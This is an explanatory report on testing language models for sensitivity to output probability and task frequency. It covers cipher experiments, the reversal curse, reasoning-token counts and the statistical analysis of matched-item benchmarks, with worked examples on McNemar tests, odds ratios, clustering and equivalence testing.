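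On the other hand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when it reasoned before answering, and from 75% to 99% on questions that require combining several probabilities. These gains are hard to explain if the model only recognises familiar phrasing, though it could be calculating correctly and still ignoring the graph. Clarke and colleagues also have no direct evidence that the commercial models were trained on CLadder data, but infer from the data's wide availability that they probably were.

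On CounterBench, a separate benchmark of causal questions with similar phrasing, the random forest scored 79.1%, while every commercial model scored between 48% and 53%. This gives serious reason to doubt any claim that a high CLadder score shows general causal reasoning. It also suggests that the commercial models don't use the same cues as the forest, since those cues would have helped them on CounterBench. The scores are oddly uniform, though. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning both performed at chance, which might reflect the prompt's demand for a one-word answer or the way the benchmark defines its correct answers, as well as a lack of skill.

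Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple model, such as a random forest, trained on the same public data. This is also a sensible check before fine-tuning models to compare them. If the simple model scores nearly as well as the language models, the examiner needs test items from an independent source.

### The objective or the data

The retraining experiments show that the data has an effect, at least in small models. But all the models were trained to predict the next token, so the experiments can't show what the same text would have produced under another objective. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases in three quite different architectures and suggest that the next-token objective may be the largest factor. That is plausible, but they could not test it because all their models shared this objective.

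Other researchers have varied the objective to study the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on a fact in one order cannot retrieve it in the other. For example, a model trained on "Dana Reyes is the mayor of Elmford" may fail to complete "The mayor of Elmford is". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how left-to-right training contributes to this. Training on the first sentence teaches the model to predict the office and town from the name, but does not directly teach it to predict the name from the office and town.

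A *masked* language model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. *Masked diffusion* models are trained similarly, but the amount of hidden text varies, and they generate an answer by gradually filling it in. When "Dana Reyes" is hidden, the same sentence does provide practice in predicting the name. The reversal curse is weaker in models trained this way, so the left-to-right objective seems to be responsible for it.

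But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models succeeded on reversed questions only if training had required them to predict the particular name the question asks for. They compared a masked language model with left-to-right models trained to restore hidden text, using four reversal benchmarks. The models' internal representations also suggested that they stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries. So the change of objective seems to work by giving the model practice in the missing direction, rather than a single fact it can use either way.

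Changing the data can also remove the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts if its training data is supplemented, even when the objective stays the same. The next-token objective does not favour a reading direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained on fully reversed text learned about as well as those trained on normal text. A model trained on reversed text would presumably have trouble with facts in the opposite direction.

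The reversal curse is best explained by the objective and the data together, because the objective determines which predictions a sentence trains and the data determines how often the model trains on each one.

The same may be true of probability gaps, but reversal tests don't measure whether a model favours likely answers. McCoy and colleagues expect that tendency in any system that models the distribution of text, which would include masked diffusion models. Testing this would require training a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on the same corpus and giving both the same matched items. If the gap were about as large in both models, left-to-right prediction could not be its main cause.

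## Testing models that reason before they answer

Most current frontier models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This could remove a probability gap by replacing one unusual answer with many ordinary steps. To decode the rot-13 message "fgnl" one letter at a time, a model writes that f becomes s, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y. It would write the same kind of line for each letter of a nonsense word. Once the four lines are in its context, they are strong evidence for "stay", and such evidence can outweigh a low output probability.

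A model generates each line of its reasoning in the same way as any other text. The line "f becomes s" is common in explanations of rot-13, whereas "f becomes t", the matching line for decoding a shift of twelve, is rare. Probability can also affect the last line, where the model joins the letters into an answer. If the letters are S, T, A and Z, the model may still write "STAY" because it is a more likely word.

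### What written steps changed in GPT-4

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested both possibilities with shift ciphers in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They took seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into exactly two tokens and sorted them into five groups by output probability, from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They encoded each string with all 25 shifts, then gave GPT-4 one worked example and asked it to decode each string one letter at a time.

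Four ways of solving the task predict different results:

| How the model decodes | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| It applies the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| It applies the rule with occasional slips | Lower for shifts that need more counting |
| It has memorised the common ciphers | A peak at 13, the commonest shift in web text |
| It favours likely answers | Higher for common words than for nonsense |

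The model writes one line per letter but doesn't write down the counting within each line. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so a shift of n needs at least min(n, 26 − n) places of counting. If a model counts each place correctly 99% of the time, it gets 81% (0.99²¹) of seven-letter words right at a shift of three, which takes 21 counts per word, and 43% (0.99⁸⁴) at a shift of twelve, which takes 84.

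GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. It jumped at 13, the shift that needs the most counting, so memorisation explains the jump better than ease does. At a shift of 13 (rot-13), GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely strings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers to separate the influences. It predicted whether an answer was right from the log probabilities of the answer and the coded text, the frequency of the shift in C4, the shift n, and min(n, 26 − n). Every term except the probability of the coded text had a statistically significant effect.

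GPT-4 had scored zero on most shifts without written steps, but it averaged 32% with them. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. With letters, the model must also find each one's place in the alphabet, and the letters form strings that can be likely or unlikely. Another prompt supplied the place of every letter. This raised accuracy, but accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13, so poor knowledge of the alphabet can't be the whole explanation.

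#### Right answers after wrong steps

Prabhakar and colleagues also checked whether the letters in GPT-4's steps matched its final answer. These are the results for 100 strings of each kind:

| Cipher and strings | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
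| Shift of four, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Shift of four, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

When decoding likely words in rot-13, GPT-4 gave 70 right answers, but its steps were right for only 16. If the steps spell "marimer", a preference for common words will change it to "mariner", which is scored as correct. The same preference causes errors when the right answer is nonsense. With a shift of four, GPT-4 gave the wrong final answer for 14 of the 21 unlikely strings that its steps had decoded correctly, compared with 7 of 26 likely ones.

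A preference for common words would not produce nonsense, so it does not explain the 19 unlikely rot-13 strings in the third results column. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 text directly from memory, which it could not do with a shift of four. The single success with a shift of four supports this explanation.

Where the steps are visible, an examiner should grade them separately from the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues report that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps across all shifts, but in three of these four rows the answers were more accurate, so an examiner shouldn't assume that the difference always runs in the same direction.

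The steps still mattered because GPT-4 needed the letters in its context. When Prabhakar and colleagues prompted it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about what it had been without any steps.

Writing out its steps did not remove GPT-4o's gap between English and nonsense texts either. In the decoding half of Musawi and Lu's open-format test, GPT-4o wrote out its letter substitutions and decoded 100% of English texts correctly at a shift of three, 80% at six and 68% at nine. For nonsense texts, the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%. Each figure is based on only 25 texts, but the differences between English and nonsense are large.

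### A model trained to reason: o1-preview

GPT-4 wrote out steps because it was prompted to. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to produce a chain of thought before every answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on the likely and unlikely sentences from the original cipher study, along with several of the other tasks. OpenAI kept the chain of thought hidden but reported how many tokens it contained.

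On the ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Gaps in points are hard to compare when accuracy is near 100%, so an odds ratio is a better measure here. Output probability also affected o1-preview's accuracy on Pig Latin, article swapping and reversing lists of words. In all four tasks, it tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely.

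Task frequency at first seemed to make no difference. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on both members of each pair, whereas every earlier model had shown a large gap on at least some of them. But many of its scores were close to 100%, which left no room for a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder:

- **Sorting.** They used lists in which every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.
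- **Ciphers.** They compared rot-13 with a shift of twelve on less likely sentences. The scores had been about equal on the likeliest sentences, but on the others o1-preview did better with rot-13.

On the acronym task, which was not made harder, o1-preview scored 100% when it joined the first letters of words and 99.9% when it joined the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used far more tokens for a cipher with a shift of twelve than for rot-13. In the other three pairs of task variants, the token counts were almost identical.

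The model is now two years old, so its scores are little evidence of how current models perform. It is still useful to make items harder when accuracy is near its ceiling, and to count tokens as a second measure.

### Making items harder without making the comparison unfair

A small difference in reliability can be nearly invisible on short items. Suppose a model gets each letter right 99.99% of the time with a common cipher and 99.9% of the time with a rare one:

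| Length of message | Common cipher | Rare cipher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 letters | 99.5% | 95.1% | 4.4 points |
| 500 letters | 95.1% | 60.6% | 34.5 points |

With 100 short messages in each set, the examiner would expect about one error in one set and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same difference in reliability would be easy to detect with the long messages.

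The change has to add the same work to both members of a pair. Lists of words beginning with "i" meet this condition because sorting in either direction then requires comparing later letters. Longer messages usually meet it too, but a reasoning model may reach its token limit on them, probably sooner with the rare cipher if it uses more tokens there. The examiner should count these cut-off answers separately from wrong ones.

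The examiner should also use pilot items to set the difficulty level before comparing the two sets. Trying several levels and reporting the one with the widest gap would exaggerate the effect.

Lowering the amount of reasoning takes less work than changing the items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, and a strict measure of consistency on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. But overall results for Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed, so reducing effort doesn't move every model's scores away from the maximum. A gap that appears only at low effort also can't be attributed to the model at higher settings.

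### What else a count of reasoning tokens can reflect

A model can use more tokens on a task without coming closer to failing it. Spelling out every word may be a sensible way to find each word's second letter, and it takes more writing than naming the first letters. The extra tokens in o1-preview's acronym task could therefore come from a careful procedure that almost always succeeds. McCoy and colleagues could not check this because the model's chain of thought was hidden.

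A reasoning model can also generate extra tokens by rechecking an odd answer after it has decoded the message. Musawi and Lu gave nonsense messages to two openly available reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B often rejected its own decoding because the result was not English, then ran out of tokens without giving an answer. It scored 0% on these messages at every shift reported. DeepSeek-R1, tested on only one message, also rechecked its decoding at length before giving the right answer. In these cases, the low probability of the output raised the token count, and probably lowered QwQ-32B's score, without making any letter harder to decode.

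DeepSeek-R1 failed all five times it had to encode the same nonsense message, even though its written steps were correct. Four of the wrong answers swapped two neighbouring letters, such as "copthz" for "coptzh", and none of them was closer to English. These look like copying errors, and they show that when a model writes correct steps but gives a wrong answer, the wrong answer isn't always more probable text than the right one.

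#### Length and difficulty

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested whether longer written reasoning reflects harder problems. They trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the written steps of a standard search algorithm called A*. The number of steps A* needs is an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. The length of the model's reasoning tracked that measure on new mazes made by the same method as the training mazes, but not on a structurally different kind of maze.

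The model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 grids even when they had no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that output length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs.

That would make token counts more relevant in one way to an examiner testing task frequency, because the test is meant to detect distance from the training data. It would also mean that a high count is not evidence of extra useful work. However, this model had about 380 million parameters and learned by imitating one algorithm's steps, so the result may not carry over to large models trained by reinforcement learning.

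Larger models do seem to reason at greater length on harder questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern on average, but it also found that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones did better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found competition problems on which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, peaked and then fell. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark. A few very long failed responses can therefore greatly raise the average length. Reporting the median, as McCoy and colleagues did, reduces this problem, and a separate median for right answers would show whether the difference in length remains when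 the model succeeds.

#### Settings and providers

Token counts are not useful for comparing models from different companies, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and report reasoning in different ways. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 reported reasoning tokens per answer and Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852, although their accuracies differed by only one point.

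Even a comparison within one model can go wrong if its settings don't work as expected. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that some providers applied reasoning even when it wasn't requested, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Opus 4.7 used no reasoning tokens on the test even with reasoning switched on. An examiner comparing results with and without reasoning should check the reasoning token counts to confirm that the two conditions differed.

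### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

The models released since o1-preview are much better at ciphers, but researchers have published few tests that could reveal a gap. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, used the seven-letter strings from the GPT-4 experiment to compare ways of writing prompts. With a plain request to reason step by step, the average accuracies over all 25 shifts included:

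| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 97.4% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 79.5% |

Although the paper is from May 2026, the models it tests date from early 2025 or before. Chen and colleagues used only the most probable of the five groups of strings, so the results can't show an effect of output probability. The results are also poorly suited to finding an effect of task frequency, because o1-preview showed that effect only on less probable answers.

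Chen and colleagues reported how accuracy at each shift changed from one prompt to another, but not the accuracy itself. The averages still limit how far accuracy could have fallen on rare shifts. With 25 strings per shift, o3-mini's 98.4% means ten errors in 625 answers. If all ten fell on one rare shift, accuracy there would be 60%. If they were spread over 22 rare shifts, accuracy on those would be about 98%. So o3-mini cannot have had a large gap across most rare shifts on these words, but it could have had one on a particular shift.

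The choice of prompt affected accuracy more than most differences in probability did. When a prompt asked o3-mini to state a strategy before decoding, its accuracy at high effort fell from 98.4% to 24.6% because many answers were in the wrong format. Anyone who sees a drop like this should read the answers before drawing conclusions about the model's ability to decode ciphers.

Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence about how these models handle unlikely answers. Adding noise to predictable texts lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 24% to 6%, though the cause is as uncertain as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they named the cipher instead of leaving the models to infer it, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 32 points and o1-mini's by 14. Much of the models' difficulty had therefore been in finding the rule.

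#### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues ran the most thorough recent test of the current frontier models, though it measures something else. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and all the questions in a family need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

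Their strict score for a family of questions is the probability that four answers drawn from the six to each question are all correct. If a model is wrong once in six tries on one question and always right on the other three, only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to that question avoid the mistake, so a single mistake lowers the family's score from 1 to one third.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average strict score, which counts a question only if all sixteen tries are correct, was 86%. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because a model's mistakes tend to fall on the same few questions.

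Most of these mistakes were errors in visual perception, not probability effects. Perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and usually involved misjudging a direction or position or miscounting objects. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors are more relevant here, but they make up less than 1% of all the answers collected. Kelly and colleagues did not pair each altered puzzle with its familiar version, so their results can't be used to calculate the difference in accuracy between the two.

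Some failures do resemble GPT-4's errors with ciphers. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 errors that models made while carrying out a simple text procedure, nearly all by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different answer. They don't report whether the written answers were more probable strings than the correct ones. Checking this would be a quick way to look for an effect of output probability.

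#### Which models researchers have tested

No published study appears to have repeated the matched-sentence tests on the strongest models of late 2026, which leaves the evidence in this state:

| Reasoning models | What researchers measured | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Gaps for output probability and task frequency | Nothing basic, but the model is old |
| o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Ciphers with likely answers | Unlikely answers, and accuracy by shift |
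| Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini | Instructions that conflict with familiar text | Matched likely and unlikely answers |
| o1-mini, QwQ-32B | Famous names among wrong options, which Abdallah and colleagues found still had some influence | Questions balanced for the fame of the right answer |
| GPT-5.4 | Analogies in a scrambled alphabet | The same puzzles in the normal alphabet |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | Consistency on easy questions | A gap for output probability, input probability or task frequency |

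The last row does not show whether these models have a gap. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic families, so sentences written to test GPT-4 would probably be too easy to reveal one. A useful test would need much longer messages or several operations in a row.

### The statistics of reinforcement learning

Next-word prediction is only one of the objectives that shape a reasoning model, and McCoy and colleagues argue that a full account of the model must consider every kind of optimisation applied to it. Palod and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the steps before it. Those steps begin as the kind of text the model already tended to write, and training strengthens whatever patterns happen to come before a correct answer.

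Rewarding only correct answers could either weaken or strengthen a model's preference for likely ones. In most problems with a checkable answer, a strange result suggests a mistake, so a model that learns to reject strange results will earn more rewards. The same habit would hurt it on a message that correctly decodes to nonsense. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have favoured chains of thought that led to plausible answers, in addition to having the usual bias toward likely text. The doubts that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote down fit this explanation.

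Reinforcement learning also has its own task frequencies, so a model may become better at the kinds of problem that developers choose most often, even if those kinds are rare on the web. If most of the training problems have short whole numbers as answers, the model may learn to prefer such numbers. Testing these predictions would require knowing which problems were used in training.

In CipherBank, Li and colleagues based one cipher on the example OpenAI had used to present o1. The full version of o1 decoded 50% of texts in that cipher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 5%. Claude did better on rot-13, at 83% against 60%. Practice with similar puzzles during reinforcement learning could explain the reversal. Reasoning models could also have a general advantage in working out unfamiliar rules, since DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well on the OpenAI-based cipher too, at 24%.

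Open models such as Olmo 3 allow a better test. An examiner could give the same matched items to the shared base model, the instruction-tuned model and the reasoning model. If the score gap between matched items differs between two of the models, the difference in their training is the likely cause, provided no score is near zero or 100%. The examiner could then search the published training problems for the tasks and answers on which the gap changed most.

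## Analysing the results, with a worked example

The conclusion from a matched comparison depends a good deal on how the examiner analyses the right and wrong answers. The results for Models A, B and C below are invented. Suppose an examiner gives Model A 200 pairs of coded messages. Both messages in a pair use the same cipher and have the same length, but one decodes to a likely sentence and the other to an unlikely one.

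| | Unlikely item right | Unlikely item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely item right | 142 | 38 | 180 |
| Likely item wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

### The gap and its uncertainty

Model A gets 90% of the likely items and 75% of the unlikely ones right, a gap of 15 points. Another 200 pairs would give a slightly different gap, and the *standard error* estimates how much it typically varies. When two models answer the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question. The same method works for one model and matched items. Each pair counts as 1 if only the likely item is right, −1 if only the unlikely item is right, and 0 otherwise:

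gap = (38 − 8) / 200 = 0.15

variance of the differences = (38 + 8) / 200 − 0.15² = 0.2075

standard error = √(0.2075 / 200) = 0.032

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.032

The interval runs from about 9 to 21 points. If the examiner had treated the paired items as two unrelated groups, the standard error would have been 3.7 points instead of 3.2. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two results in a pair usually agree. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare compressed models with their originals, which give the same result on most questions. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

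*McNemar's test* checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 46 pairs in which one item is right and the other wrong:

McNemar's statistic = (38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 19.6

If the likelihood of the answer made no difference, each of these 46 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 19.6 in only about one test in 100,000.

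Removing the other 154 pairs would leave the statistic at 19.6 but raise the gap to 30/46, or 65 points. Kübler and colleagues use this property of the statistic to save computing time, cutting a large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions on which two versions of a model disagreed. An examiner can use a test shortened this way to detect a gap, but not to report its size.

These formulas are approximations that work poorly for small samples. A useful rule, followed in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), is to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. For a single accuracy, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained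 the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the usual formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

### Comparing gaps near the ceiling

Model B gets 99% of the likely items and 97% of the unlikely ones right. Its gap is negligible next to Model A's in percentage points, but not when measured by the *odds ratio*. The *odds* of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the odds ratio is the odds for likely items divided by the odds for unlikely items.

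| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, likely items | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy, unlikely items | 75% | 97% |
| Gap | 15 points | 2 points |
| Odds, likely items | 90/10 = 9 | 99/1 = 99 |
| Odds, unlikely items | 75/25 = 3 | 97/3 = 32.3 |
| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Model B makes far fewer mistakes, but it is about three times as likely to make one when the correct answer is unlikely as when it is likely. The raw accuracy gap can't show this when accuracy is close to 100%, because a model that gets 99% of likely items right has hardly any room to do better on them.

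The gap in points is more useful for deciding whether to use the model, because it gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 items. The odds ratio is better for comparing how much output probability influences models with different accuracies. It also fits the argument from Bayes' rule, in which the prior multiplies the odds of one candidate answer over another. But equal odds ratios do not prove that two models have the same bias, because the ratio also depends on how close each model comes to failing on each item.

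The choice of scale also matters for real results. In the cipher test, the gaps of 38 points for GPT-4 and 45 for o1-preview look similar, but the odds ratios are about 7 and 13. With 100 sentences per set, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

The estimate for Model B is also uncertain. On 200 pairs, Model B would miss two likely items and six unlikely ones. If these eight errors were all in different pairs, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.29, so the examiner would need more pairs or, as with o1-preview, harder ones.

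In multiple-choice tests, guessing also narrows the gap, because it raises low scores more than high ones. Qian and colleagues describe one rescaling that subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, then divides by the difference between 100% and that expected accuracy. With four options, 90% becomes 87% and 75% becomes 67%, so a gap of 15 points becomes 20.

### How the mix of items sets the headline score

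A benchmark's headline score depends on how many of its items have likely answers. If the share of likely-answer items is *w*, Model A's expected score is:

score = w × 90% + (1 − w) × 75%

Model C gets 172 of the 200 likely items right and 170 of the unlikely ones, or 86% and 85%. The mix of items determines which model comes out ahead:

| Share of likely-answer items | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
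| 80% | 87% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 78% | 85.2% |

Both models are the same in every row. An examiner who knows roughly what share of likely answers to expect in actual use can put it into the formula. Otherwise, reporting the two accuracies separately is safer.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives a real example of reweighting on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Choosing projects at random and then taking the same number of tasks from each lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark. Weighting the tasks so that their difficulty matched that of the full set removed most of this error.

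The examiner also has to decide which items the score should describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Model A's interval of 9 to 21 points concerns generalized accuracy, because it treats the 200 pairs as a sample of all the pairs the examiner could have written. It doesn't cover other ciphers or tasks.

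### Regression on the item results

Items in an existing benchmark seldom come in matched pairs. A logistic regression can adjust for several differences between them at once:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b₁ × output log probability + b₂ × log task frequency + b₃ × length + b₄ × difficulty + item effect + template effect

Each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio. If b₁ is 0.5, a one-unit increase in the answer's log probability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.5, or 1.65, when the other properties stay the same. Because the properties have very different units, McCoy and colleagues first divided each one by its standard deviation.

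The item effect allows for items that are unusually hard for reasons the examiner hasn't measured. The template effect does the same for groups of items that share a pattern. A regression with such effects is called a *mixed model*. It needs several answers to each item, from repeated samples, different prompts or different models, because a single wrong answer could be due to either a hard item or bad luck.

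Adding an effect for each pair can change the odds ratio. For Model A, a regression without pair effects gives 3.0, which compares the two whole sets. With pair effects, it gives about 38/8, or 4.75, which compares the two items within a pair. Both are correct, but a reader who compares one model's 3.0 with another's 4.75 may wrongly conclude that the models differ.

The measure of difficulty must not already include the effect under study. If the examiner estimates difficulty from other models' error rates, items with unlikely answers will count as difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will remove part of the gap. The number of steps in the procedure is a better measure. Human ratings are another option, but NIST's *New Report*, summarising work by Keller and colleagues, notes that question writers' ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions on a science benchmark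 were for 22 language models.

#### When predictors move together

If all the common tasks in a test also have likely answers, a regression can't separate task frequency from output probability. The *variance inflation factor* (VIF) measures this problem:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. McCoy and colleagues treated a VIF above 5 as excessive, which corresponds to an R² above 0.8. In their article-swapping task, the VIFs for input and output probability were over 10, so the standard errors were more than three times what they would have been with unrelated predictors. They removed input probability from the regression, which gave a clear result for probability in general but couldn't show whether the input or the output was responsible. To find out, they had to run the four-version experiment that exchanged input and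 output.

The overlap between predictors is often small enough to ignore. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), the frequency and predictability of 4,081 phrases had a correlation of 0.34 for one model, which gives a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1.13.

A regression also can't give a finite estimate if a model gets every item in one condition wrong, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this by adding a weak Bayesian prior that favours moderate coefficients.

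To test whether two models have different gaps, the examiner can add an interaction term between model and output probability. Finding a significant gap in one model but not in the other doesn't show that the gaps differ, since they may be almost the same size. With more models, false alarms become likely. Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes fitting a single mixed model to the results of all the language models, then correcting for the number of comparisons.

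### Clusters, prompts and repeated answers

The standard error of 3.2 points assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. Suppose instead that the examiner made them from 40 templates, with five pairs each, and that the differences for pairs from the same template have a correlation ρ of 0.3. The *design effect* for clusters of m pairs is then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

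The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, to 4.8 points, and the interval widens to about 6 to 24 points. McNemar's statistic would also overstate the evidence. Miller gives a formula for *clustered standard errors* that estimates this correlation from the results. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

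Templates can matter even more than this. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten versions of each of ten templates. With the ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary, so the best remedy is to write more of them.

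If the mix of items changes from draw to draw, the effect can look like clustering. Qiu found that the design-effect formula also worked fairly well on a mathematics benchmark when the "clusters" were just combinations of subject and difficulty level. Keeping the same mix in every draw removed the extra variation.

If the examiner asks each item with several prompts, they should average the results for each item before calculating the differences, because treating every prompt as a new item would make the interval too narrow. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Picking the best prompt for likely items and a different one for unlikely items would make the comparison unfair, because the prompt would differ as well as the answer.

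Repeated answers from the same model also need averaging, which reduces the noise in each item's result but not the variation between items. In an example by Miller where item difficulty is evenly spread, averaging two answers per item reduces the variance of the average score by a third and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, is not a good substitute. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.6 will always get it right at temperature zero, and a model with probability 0.4 will always get it wrong. The gap at temperature zero can therefore differ from the gap under normal settings.

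### Choosing the number of pairs

Before testing, the examiner should work out how many pairs are needed to detect a gap of a given size. A simplified version of Miller's formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, is:

number of pairs = 7.85 × variance of the differences / gap²

The variance has to come from a pilot test or earlier results. If one item is right and the other wrong in 23% of pairs, as for Model A, the formula gives:

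| True gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 73 |
| 10 points | 173 |
| 5 points | 715 |
| 3 points | 1,998 |

With the clustering described above, each required number of pairs would be 2.2 times as large. Detecting Model B's two-point gap would take about 780 pairs, because only 4% of its pairs disagree.

More answers per question can partly make up for having few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

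### Supporting a claim of no gap

Model C's one-point gap comes from 14 pairs in which only the likely item is right and 12 in which only the unlikely one is. McNemar's statistic is 0.15, far from significant. But as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence, since a small enough test can't detect any difference. GPT-4's cipher results show the danger of assuming equivalence. When McCoy and colleagues used a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 was not significantly different from its accuracy with a shift of two, but the difference from a shift of twelve was highly significant.

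To support a claim of no gap, the examiner can use an *equivalence test*. The examiner first chooses, in advance, a margin below which a gap would be too small to matter. *Two one-sided tests* (TOST) then check whether the data rule out a gap beyond the margin in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the data do so if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

Model C narrowly fails at a margin of 5 points because its interval runs from −3.2 to 5.2 (standard error 2.5 points). The same proportions in 400 pairs would give an interval of −2.0 to 4.0, which would pass.

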